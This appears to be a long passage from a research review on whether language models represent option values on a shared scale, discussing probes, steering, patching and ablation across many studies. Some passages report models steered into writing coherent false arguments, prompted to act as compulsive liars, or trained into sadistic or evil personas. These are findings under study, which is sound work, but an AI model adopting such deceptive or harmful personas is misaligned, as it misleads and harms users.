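The format of a prompt can also shift scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), chat formatting changed the level of truth probes' scores, so the researchers rescaled each probe to make false statements average 0 and true ones 1. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that instructing a model to judge correctness changes how well truth probes transfer. A transfer test should therefore use the same format and instructions for every kind of option. Rescaling each kind separately would be a mistake because it forces the kinds to agree, which assumes the shared scale that the test is meant to detect.

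### Task preferences in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg and colleagues ran transfer tests on Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B in a study posted in May 2026 and since revised. The models chose between tasks from five public collections, including real users' requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. The study's probes predicted each task's fitted utility from activations at the end of a prompt that contained only that task.

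On new tasks from the same mix of topics, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. To test transfer, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the other, repeating this for each topic. The correlation fell slightly in Gemma, to 0.834, and somewhat more in Qwen, to 0.872.

These figures give some evidence about offsets, because Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all topics before calculating the correlation. In the four-option example, leaving out each kind in turn and pooling the predictions gives a correlation of −0.6, even though the order within each kind is perfect. Correlations above 0.8 make large errors in level unlikely for most topics, but errors in a few topics could easily go unnoticed. With 14 topics of equal size, an otherwise perfect probe that scored one average topic a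 standard deviation too high would still have a correlation of 0.97.

Pooled results also depend on whether the probe places whole topics correctly. Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could do well by detecting a few broad differences, such as harmfulness, without ordering the tasks within a topic. Fitting a separate slope and offset for each held-out topic would show how well the probe places topics and how well it orders the tasks within them.

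The baseline probe, trained on a separate text encoder's embedding of each task, predicted the utilities less well than the probe trained on activations for both Gemma and Qwen, and the gap was larger on held-out topics. The activations therefore contain information about preferences that is harder to extract from the encoder's embeddings.

An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used another baseline, the pretrained version of Gemma before its training as an assistant. Probes on its activations predicted the assistant's preferences on held-out topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the assistant's own activations. The pretrained model had not made any of the choices. It may represent what an assistant would prefer, or complex descriptive features that correlate with those preferences. In either case, a probe can transfer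 well across topics without reading a score that the network uses to choose.

### Changing the preferences but not the tasks

If a probe detects only the description of a task, its score should stay the same when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues changed the preferences by adding instructions such as "You hate cheese", then measured how the model's choices and the probe's scores moved. In the harder versions, the subject appeared in an unrelated type of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. Across the targeted tasks, changes in score and changes in choices had a correlation of 0.86.

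Other prompts set two preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious. Such prompts don't specify how much each preference should count, so the model had to settle the trade-off itself. The probe's score followed the result, and the correlation was 0.88. A shared scale would combine competing considerations into one number in this way.

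In the most precise version, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, so that it expressed a dislike of a subject instead of an interest in it. They then compared the shift in score for a task on that subject with the shifts for 49 other tasks. The matching task's score shifted most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

These results make it unlikely that the probe reads only fixed properties of the task. But the added sentence also affects the activations, and a descriptive feature such as "this task matches something the prompt praised" would change in the same way, so it could also explain the results. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

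### Transfer between personas

A persona is a character that a language model plays, and personas can have very different preferences. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six of them, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They fitted separate utilities for each persona and for the default assistant, then applied the probe trained on one of these to the model's activations when it played another.

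Across the 42 combinations, the average correlation was about 0.44. In every combination, the probe predicted the new persona's preferences better than the training persona's utilities did, so it was not just repeating the preferences it had learned from. But it still carried many of them over. In the 30 combinations without the default assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities but only 0.43 with the new persona's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average transfer correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

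This kind of transfer cannot test slope and offset. Each persona's utilities come from a separate fit with its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a utility of 1.0 for the slacker can't be compared with a utility of 1.0 for the mathematician. The result concerns whether different personas use related signals. A network could score all of one persona's options on a shared scale without using the same scale for every persona.

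The directions of the personas' probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. This doesn't establish that the signals are separate, because cosine similarity can be misleading in activation space. The activations Ying and colleagues studied varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can agree along those directions and still have a low cosine similarity because they differ at random along the rest. For Ying and colleagues' truth probes, ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that weighted directions by how much the activations varied along them explained 98%.

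Transfer nearly disappeared when the persona came from further training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and applied the default assistant's probe to it, which gave a correlation of −0.10. Applying the sadist's probe to the default assistant gave 0.05. When each probe was tested on its own persona, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.71.

This failure may be specific to that model or that persona. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe beat the same utility baseline for all 11 characters tested, which other researchers had trained into the model. For a misaligned character whose preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.14, the probe reached 0.25. These figures use the best layer for each character, which favours the probe.

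### Steering one task against another

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects choices. While Gemma processed a pair of tasks, the researchers added the direction to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. The change was at most 6% of the activations' average length at layer 23. Across 150 pairs, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering towards it.

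In the earlier report, steering moved choices by only about 17% on pairs where Gemma had no firm preference, while random directions had almost no effect. That experiment used a direction from layer 31, but the later study found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. Probes predict preferences best from layer 26 onwards, so the network may not use a score in the layer where it is easiest to read. The exact size of the newer effect is less certain than it looks, because the researchers settled on the 6% limit after seeing results, and 38 of the 150 pairs shared a task with the pairs they had used to choose the layer.

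Steering with the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of every prompted persona. It could make the evil character pick a harmless task over a harmful one, against its instructions. This is good evidence that the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

If the direction is a score on a shared scale, a push of a given size should help a task equally against any other task, whatever kinds of task they are. Steering both tasks at once is a poor test, because the strongest pushes take the probability close to 0% or 100% for all kinds of pair. Gilg and colleagues got more revealing results when they steered only one task. Its chance of being chosen changed by about 50 percentage points between the strongest negative and positive pushes, for every kind of pair. With two harmless tasks, however, nearly all of the change came from pushing the task down, while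 pushing it up left its chance at about 50%. When the pair included a harmful task, pushes in either direction had about the same size of effect.

Harmless tasks may already be near the top of a scale that levels off. The evil persona dislikes harmless tasks and so should score them lower, and consistent with this explanation, the same positive push raised a harmless task's chance of being chosen above 70% under that persona. A scale that levels off can still be shared, but a linear probe would then overstate the differences among the best options. If levelling off is not the explanation, the direction may affect a rule about unwelcome tasks more than a general comparison of worth.

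In Gemma, the choice seems to form after the layers where steering works. Gilg and colleagues gave the model the same two tasks in both orders and patched activations from one prompt into the other at the marker that ends the user's turn. Patches up to layer 24 almost never changed the choice, but patches at layers 28 to 34 reversed it more than half the time. Part of the patched signal was only the position of the chosen task. When the new prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the patch still moved the choice to the expected position in about 31% of cases, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same. Activations from this marker in a two-task prompt could therefore mislead a probe for worth, which is another reason to train the probe on single-task prompts.

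### Good prediction without control in Qwen

In Qwen, the probe predicted preferences better than in Gemma, but steering along its direction affected choices much less. At the most responsive of six layers, steering changed the choice probability by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma at the same relative strength. At up to 40 times that strength, the effect stayed between 5 and 17 points and did not grow consistently.

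The Qwen experiment was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models. Qwen may use the score in a way this method can't influence, or the probe may have found a signal that doesn't affect the choice. The high correlation fits both explanations equally well.

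### Other directions that predict preferences

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction was the only one that encoded preferences in Gemma. They removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each new direction was perpendicular to the earlier ones, yet the new probes predicted preferences on new tasks almost as well as the first. But on held-out topics, their performance collapsed after the first removal.

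This contrast is some of the study's best evidence for a common signal. Many directions can predict preferences within familiar topics, much as the toy probe can use the label, but only the original direction also worked on new topics. However, the next direction predicted other personas' preferences about as well as the original (median correlation 0.55 versus 0.58), so one direction doesn't capture everything that determines preferences.

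The original direction is also not necessary for Gemma's choices. When the researchers removed it while Gemma was choosing, the model made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs. Other directions may carry enough of the same information, or the model may not normally rely on this one. Removing a random direction unexpectedly changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%, possibly because random directions overlap more with parts of the activations that hold very large values. A fairer control would remove directions that account for the same amount of activity as the original one.

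### One axis for goodness and truth

Gilg and colleagues discuss a finding that they describe as closely related and that covers more than choices between tasks. It concerns the Valence–Assent Axis, a direction that researchers identified in Qwen2.5-14B and tested in seven other language models. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and recorded the activations just before its answer. They then took the first principal component, which is the direction along which these activations varied most.

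The researchers used the same method to find axes for two other kinds of judgment. The models classified words as positive or negative, and they judged whether claims about alphabetical order, such as that one letter comes before another, were right. In Qwen2.5-14B, positions along the value axis correlated at 0.96 with positions along the word axis and at 0.995 with positions along the alphabetical-order axis. Across the eight models, these correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for words and from 0.74 to nearly 1 for alphabetical order.

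Steering along the axis also changed judgments. Steering in the positive direction made all eight models more likely to support the statements and to call news headlines positive. On factual questions, steering a model towards the wrong answer made it more likely to write a false but coherent argument for that answer.

The axis seems to follow the model's answers more closely than the truth. Gemma-2 9B answered only half of the alphabetical questions correctly. The axis separated the claims the model called right from those it called wrong with an AUROC of 1.00, but separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.71. Seven of the eight models showed a difference in this direction. In the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, the axis separated true from false claims better than it separated the model's answers.

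Answer position is unlikely to explain the whole result. In the two-choice questions about values and headlines, the favourable answer always came first (for example, A for support and B for opposition), so an axis from these questions could partly represent "pick the first answer". But ratings from 0 to 9 produced a similar axis, and steering also affected choices between pairs of words whose order the researchers had balanced.

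### Whether a broad signal is a score or a sign of assent

Finding a direction that works for values, sentiment and facts doesn't establish that they share a scale. The correlations between the axes ignore slope and offset, and these can't be fitted afterwards because the models never chose between a good policy and a true claim about the alphabet. Without such choices, nothing determines which policy should have the same score as which claim.

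Breadth is more informative about what the signal measures. A supported policy, a positive word and a correct claim are alike in that the model judges each favourably. Assent, a readiness to accept or endorse something, would therefore explain the axis even if the model does not compare their worth.

The preference probe from Gilg and colleagues also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, although they trained it only on choices between tasks. In Gemma, the gap was 1.9 standard deviations, and it reversed to −1.84 when a prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar. Both results are what we should expect if the probe measures what the model's current character would endorse. If it measured how much the model likes a task, there would be no obvious reason for true statements to score higher.

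Probes trained on truth and morality also respond to endorsement. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained such probes on uncontroversial examples without any persona, then applied them to controversial statements while models played a liberal or a conservative. The ratings of truth and morality shifted towards the persona's politics. The persona also changed how concepts related to each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (correlation 0.75), and words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" under the conservative persona (0.79). With no persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost unrelated to how close it was to "good".

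However, truth probes appear to measure a mixture of what the model treats as true and what its current character accepts. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and tested claims that are false today but that those figures would have believed. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), these claims scored 0.43, while true claims from the same era scored 0.86. The training had raised the false claims' scores by only 0.05.

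A broad direction may also be a combination of narrower signals that the model uses separately. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along directions for particular kinds of truth and a general direction that predicted truth across all their datasets. On factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly widened the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one, by 0.05 on average. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. In the four-option example, the probe that adds label and size is the same kind of sum.

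A probe's reading can reflect both assent and preference. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained used prompts that contained a task but no question to agree with, so it may have read the model's willingness to do the task. In one of their steering examples, Gemma's rating of its own willingness went from 0 to 12, although the scale ran from 1 to 10. Willingness is a score on a shared scale if it has degrees, allows comparisons between different kinds of task and influences which task the model chooses.

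Reversing the question would help distinguish this kind of score from assent to an answer. A researcher could show a model two tasks and ask in one prompt which it would rather do, and in another which it would rather avoid. Each task's score should stay the same in both prompts, and only the final choice should reverse. A signal of assent should instead be higher for whichever task answers the question. The researcher could also compare a question about facts with one about preferred outcomes. A model might pick a sad real event over a pleasant fictional one when asked which happened, but pick the fictional one when asked which it would prefer to happen. A score for how good the events are should be higher for the fictional event both times.

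## Testing whether changing the score changes the choice

A probe can accurately predict a network's choices from a signal that doesn't affect them. To find out whether choices depend on a candidate score, a researcher has to raise one option's score and see whether the network picks that option more often. Neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes, while the monkey considers an offer. Edits to a neural network can be far more precise, but they can also change a choice without changing any score.

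### What steering, patching and ablation can establish

Steering tests whether a signal is sufficient to change a choice. If adding a direction to B1's activations makes the network pick B1 more often, later layers must respond to that direction. But the edit can push activations to values that no real prompt produces, so those layers may not rely on the direction in ordinary choices.

The researcher has to steer one option at a time, or steer two options in opposite directions. Choices depend on the differences between scores, so adding 1.0 to every score changes no choices. Steering a whole prompt along a score might therefore have no effect, even if the score is genuine.

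Patching avoids most unnatural values because it uses activations from a real prompt, but it copies everything at the chosen place. If the researcher takes B1's activations from a prompt that describes a better version of B1, the patch copies the new description as well as any new score. Copying only the component along the candidate direction reduces this problem.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the signal to make its choices. If a researcher removed all the scores in the evaluator network, it would choose between any two options at random. It would also choose at random if the ablation stopped it from reading the options, so a loss of preference is ambiguous. A null result is ambiguous too, as it was when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma.

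### Controls

Almost any large enough edit changes a network's behaviour, so researchers compare each edit with one of equal size in a random direction. *H-Probes* (2026) looked for tree-like structure in language models' activations. Removing the dimensions that one probe found lowered accuracy by 5.49 percentage points on mathematics problems that the model had previously solved. Removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it by 2.75 points, so about half of the damage was unrelated to what the probe found.

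Random directions are a weak control because they mostly miss the few directions along which activations vary. A stricter control uses a direction that has an unrelated meaning but along which activations vary as much as they do along the score direction.

The size of the edit can also affect which option the network chooses. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives mathematically that as steering gets stronger, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. Different tokens peak at different strengths, so a large edit can favour a different option from a small one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the log-odds of a preferred answer. In its model, steering shifts the log-odds more when the direction matches the preference more closely, but the effect decays as the activations leave their usual range. Small edits, no larger than the differences between real prompts,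 are therefore the most informative.

The effect should also be confined to the edited option. If a researcher raises B1's score, choices between A1 and A2 should stay the same, and the model should choose B1 more often whether the prompt lists it first or second. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) tested a Qwen model that answered questions from one of two documents, using both document orders, several steering strengths and a random direction as a control. The model normally used document 2 in 51.5% of cases. Steering one way raised this to 74.7% and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%, while the random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The steering direction clearly affects which document the model uses, but it may only select a source, without representing either document as better.

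A last control is to test the model's performance on other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a model explained how heat ages a rubber band. Removing its language neurons made its grammar faulty but left its physics correct, while removing its physical-reasoning neurons did the reverse. General damage would not produce this pattern. For preference steering, the equivalent is to check that the model still writes sensibly. Gilg and colleagues found that coherence declined beyond their 6% limit, and at a strength of 10% only about 90% of Gemma's answers passed the coherence check.

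### A prediction specific to a shared scale

These controls can show that an edit changes a choice for a specific reason, but not that the reason is a score on a shared scale. A shared scale implies a stronger prediction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 1.0 to B1's score raises the log-odds of choosing B1 by 1.0 against any rival, because the rival's score has not changed.

The table shows the result for the four-option example and for two edits to the rule network, which follows its ranking 95% of the time. One edit raises B1's size by 1.0, and the other changes B1's label from B to A.

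| B1 against | Evaluator network, score raised by 1.0 | Rule network, size raised by 1.0 | Rule network, label changed to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 27% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 5% → 50% |
| A2 | 38% → 62% | 5% → 5% | 5% → 95% |
| B2 | 62% → 82% | 95% → 95% | 95% → 95% |

In the rule network, raising the size has no effect. Changing the label raises the log-odds of choosing B1 by 2.9 against A1 and by 5.9 against A2, but does not change them against B2. A researcher who tested only B1 against A1 would see a strong steering effect in both networks.

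The comparison must use log-odds because equal changes in score produce unequal changes in probability. If B1 faced a rival worth 5.0, the same edit would raise its chance only from 1.8% to 4.7%. A constant position bias also cancels when the researcher compares the log-odds for the same prompt before and after the edit. The test works best when the rival is worth about as much as the edited option, because occasional random errors distort the log-odds most when one option nearly always wins.

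A stricter version of the test uses the probe's units. If an edit raises the probe's reading by 1.0, the log-odds should also rise by 1.0, and the same should hold for an edit to an A option. This would test whether a unit of score has the same effect on the choice for both kinds of option.

A network that only adds up differences attribute by attribute would also pass. But passing would rule out the toy rule network and any other network that responds to B1's improvement only when B1 is compared with another B.

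No published experiment appears to have tested whether the shift is equal against every rival. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They extracted directions for 171 emotion concepts from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed short stories about characters with those emotions. They also had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone commit fraud, with each pair shown in both orders. They then calculated an Elo rating for each activity from the model's choices.

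The "blissful" direction was more active on the words for activities that the model preferred (correlation 0.71), and the "hostile" direction was less active on them (−0.74). The researchers then steered on the words for only half of the activities and repeated all the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion directions, the size of the effect correlated with how well each direction had predicted preferences before steering (correlation 0.85).

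On the Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a gain of 212 points corresponds to 1.2 in log-odds. Elo ratings usually have a fixed average, so the unsteered activities may have lost 212 points, in which case the gap between the two halves grew by twice as much. Either figure is an average over rivals, so the steered activities could have gained equally against every rival, or a lot against some and nothing against others.

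The experiment would supply most of the data for the missing test. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model's logits for the answers "A" and "B", whose difference is the log-odds of the choice. Each steering run included 1,024 pairs of one steered and one unsteered activity. For each steered activity, a researcher could calculate how far the log-odds moved against each of the 32 unsteered activities it was paired with and check whether the shifts were equal. When Gilg and colleagues steered single tasks, they reported the change in probability by type of pair, which is too coarse for this test.

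### A value signal that does not make an option more attractive

A value signal can affect behaviour without scoring options. The clearest evidence comes from *The Value Axis*, in which Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey looked for a direction in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that indicates how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from 300 conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.6. In each one, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after every attempt. At some point the player discovers the criterion and from then on satisfies it on the first try. The researchers took the first paragraph after the discovery and compared the activations before and after the word or symbol that satisfied the criterion. The value axis is the average difference between them. In layers 21 and 22, it also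 separated the "before" activations from the "after" activations for 25 new criteria, with an AUROC above 0.95.

The axis tracked confidence in unrelated tasks. After Qwen answered a competition mathematics problem, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct. Activations along the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no", and the pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. Before Qwen replied, the axis already separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Activations were lower in solutions where the model changed course with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and they dropped just before those phrases. They were also higher for correct computer code than for versions with errors.

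Steering activations along the axis changed Qwen's behaviour. Pushing activations up made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing activations down had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the solution would fail, pushing activations up made Qwen less likely to answer "yes", so the direction does not simply promote that word.

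Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the axis was involved in choices. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. On average, the models picked the trained word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards.

When the researchers wrote each word in turn into the model's response, the axis ranked the trained word highest 21% of the time before training and 36.2% afterwards. In the user's prompt, where the model first encounters the options, that figure rose only from 19.3% to 20.2% in ten of the trained models. Training had greatly changed what the models chose while barely changing this supposed score on the options in the prompt.

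Steering also gave no evidence that the value axis carries an option score. In the original Qwen model, the researchers pushed the activations of one listed word along the axis and measured how often the model picked that word. The model picked it most often, about 38% of the time, with almost no steering, and less often when they pushed hard in either direction. If the axis carried an option score, pushing one way should raise the rate and pushing the other way should lower it. A fall in both directions is more like the effect of making the word harder to read.

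These results fit the idea that the axis represents a state value, which rates the whole situation and so cannot rank the listed words. In the four-option example, the choice between A1 and B1 has a state value of 1.73. Raising it to 2.73 doesn't change the scores of A1 and B1, which stay at 2.0 and 1.0, so the network still picks A1 73% of the time. Once Qwen has written a word, that word is part of the situation. If training has rewarded the word, the situation is now better, and the value along the axis rises.

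A state value explains more of the results than a chosen value does. Both would rise after the answer, but the axis also changes during a mathematical solution, where the model is not choosing from a list. A state value also explains an odd side effect of the training. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as they did when steered upwards.

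A steering experiment can fail because the researcher edited the wrong place, but a second direction makes that explanation less likely here. Jiang and colleagues built a "boundary axis" from the difference between the first paragraph after the discovery and the paragraph in which the discovery happened, before any positive feedback. When they steered a listed word along this axis in layer 19, the model picked it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Steering words in the prompt can therefore influence the choice near layer 21, where the researchers read the value axis.

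After training, the boundary axis also ranked the trained word higher in both the prompt and the response, so it is the better candidate for an option score. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. The evidence for this is still weak, because the rise to 44.1% is only 0.27 in log-odds, comes from ten words in one model, and could mean that steering made the word more noticeable.

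### Removing value neurons

Ablation can produce much larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether a model would solve a problem. They ranked the activation dimensions by the size of the probe's weights and called the highest-ranked ones value neurons. They set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. The model normally solved 75.2% of the problems in the MATH500 mathematics test.

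| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The next-token neurons came from a probe with the same design but trained to predict the next token. The last two columns show results for neurons chosen by the size of the network's own weights and by Wanda, a method for finding which parts of a network matter most. Removing value neurons did far more damage than removing any of the control neurons, so the damage does not come just from removing 1% of the activations.

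Xu and colleagues also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy changed less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

This comparison rules out a total breakdown, but the tasks differ in more than their need for a value signal. Worked solutions are usually much longer than factual answers, which gives a damaged network more chances to go wrong. If an edit adds a 0.1% risk of a fatal error at every token, a 10-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time, but a 500-token solution does so only 61% of the time. The factual tests also covered only layer 2, where accuracy on MATH500 fell least. Accuracy fell to 1.2% in layer 5, and without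 a factual test there, general damage could explain the drop.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different solutions might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with dimensions that normally have very large values. Zeroing such a dimension is a much bigger change than zeroing a typical one. The researchers partly tested the second confound in layer 2, where removing the dimensions known for extremely large activations slightly raised accuracy on MATH500, to 76.0%, while removing another set of unusual dimensions lowered it to 65.8%. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication that improved their understanding of the results.

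Even if the neurons carry value, a loss of accuracy without them does not show that the network scores options. Xu and colleagues define value as the probability of reaching a correct answer from the current point. They measured the neurons' predictive power at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so this is a state value, which rates the model's current position rather than each option. A network might use such a signal to control how carefully it works or when it checks a step, and removing the signal would then lower accuracy.

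Accuracy also doesn't show which option a change to the neurons favors. A network can get a mathematics problem wrong because it can't compare two possible steps, but also because it can't add, follow its own notation or stop at the right time. The multiple-choice science questions would allow a more relevant test. If the neurons score answers, increasing their activity on the words of one answer should make the network choose that answer, even when it is wrong.

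### Pain and pleasure in a number game

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-9B choose directly between options. Their question comes from the debate about AI welfare, but they draw no conclusions about whether the model has experiences. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the goal of maximising its total. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" or "excruciating".

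| Condition | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

These choices alone are weak evidence of a graded trade-off. Gemma avoided 3 even when the pain was "extremely mild", though a shared scale could produce this if even the slightest pain outweighed a point. The pleasure results are harder to explain with a shared scale. Gemma usually gave up a point for a pleasure rated 1 out of 10, but not for an "exhilarating" one. The format of the description mattered more than the intensity, which suggests a learned response to particular wordings.

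The probing results are similarly ambiguous. In every type of activation that Bianco and Shiller examined, a linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first or second layer. The prompts' wording explains much of this, since a baseline that only counted words reached an effective AUROC of 0.741. Other probes predicted the numerical intensity, and the best explained 81% of the variation for pain and 87% for pleasure. Bianco and Shiller fitted and tested all of these probes on the same prompts, so the figures don't show how well the probes would work on new ones.

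To steer the model, they subtracted the average activations in pain prompts from those in pleasure prompts and added the resulting direction to the last token of the prompt. They measured the margin, which is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", or the log-odds of 2 over 3. It averaged 1.25 without steering, which is a 78% chance of choosing 2 over 3. In layer 15, the strongest positive steering raised it to 2.19 (90%) and the strongest negative steering lowered it to −0.31 (42%). Steering the output of attention in layer 14 had a larger effect, moving the margin between about −0.94 (28%) and 3.25 (96%).

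The effect of steering varied by layer. In layer 13, positive steering lowered the margin to 0.56 and negative steering raised it to 1.81, the opposite of the result in layers 12 and 14. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the network represents the information differently at different depths. They also steered in layer 15 along the direction that the model's output stage uses to tell "2" from "3". At the same strength, this moved the margin by 50 to 59, compared with about 1 to 1.6 for the pain–pleasure direction. This confirmed that their method could change the answer and that the pain–pleasure direction had a much weaker influence.

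They report that doses from −2 to 2 had essentially no effect in layer 15, and that the effect appeared mainly at larger doses. The measurement may have been too coarse to detect the effect of small doses. If the margin changed linearly with dose up to the strongest dose of 200, a dose of 2 would change it by only 0.009. All the margins they report are multiples of 1/32, so rounding would probably hide a change that small.

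Patching and ablation had little effect. Replacing the activations in layer 15 with the average from pleasure prompts or from pain prompts left the margin at exactly 1.25. Removing the pain–pleasure direction lowered it to 1.125. Replacing the outputs of all 16 attention heads in layer 14 produced a difference of 0.19 between the pleasure and pain versions, more than any single head did. Bianco and Shiller interpret this as a distributed mechanism with backups. They also examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, which is another reason to expect small effects, because later layers can still use the description of pain or pleasure earlier in the prompt.

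Another problem with treating the direction as a score is that it might only promote the answer "2". Pain always came with option 3 and pleasure with option 2, so both were reasons to choose 2. A direction that made an option's consequence more pleasant should favour 3 in the pain prompts and 2 in the pleasure prompts, and averaging the two kinds of prompt could hide these opposite effects. A direction that only promoted the answer "2" would favour it in both. Attaching pain and pleasure to each option equally often, and reporting their effects separately, would distinguish these explanations.

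### Changing a choice without changing a score

The most direct way an edit can mislead is by promoting an answer's label. In the number game in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, editing a single activation changed a model's answer from 17 to 15, probably in this way. Both answers began with 1, so the edit, made before the model started answering, took effect only at the second digit. Relabelling the options or swapping their order exposes the problem, because a real score should move with the option, while a push towards "A" or "2" should stay with the label.

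An edit can also make all preferences weaker. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models that chose between phrases such as "men and women" and "women and men". Steering mainly changed how strongly a model favoured the order it already preferred in each language, rather than pushing every language towards the same order. In Turkish, for example, it weakened a preference for "women and men", which made "men and women" more likely.

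An edit that shrinks every difference in score can look like an increase in one option's score if that option is compared only with higher-scoring ones. For example, if an edit to the evaluator network halves every difference, B1's chance of being chosen rises from 27% to 38% against A1 and from 38% to 44% against A2, as if B1's score had increased. But against B2, it falls from 62% to 56%. A steering experiment should therefore include comparisons with options that the edited option normally beats, as well as pairs that don't contain it.

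Some edits change how the model understands the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined edits that remove language-specific information from a model's middle layers, which can improve its mathematics in less common languages. Replacing the worked examples and answer cue in the prompt with English or Chinese versions produced gains of a similar size without any edit. With those prompts, the model also tended to answer in the wrong language. The edit may work the same way, by moving the model into an English or Chinese context, rather than by removing noise from a shared reasoning process.

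The equivalent problem for option scores is that an edit can change the option's meaning. Steering the words "format data into tables" with a "blissful" direction might make the model represent a more enjoyable activity and then score that activity as usual. The direction would then affect the choice by changing the score, without being the score itself. Asking the model to describe the option while the edit is active can detect large changes in meaning.

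Salience is harder to rule out. An edit may make the model pay more attention to an option's words, and the model may then name that option more often without rating it higher. If the extra attention adds a fixed amount to the option's log-odds, the effect passes the equal-log-odds test. Changing the options' labels or order would not remove it either, because the extra attention follows the option.

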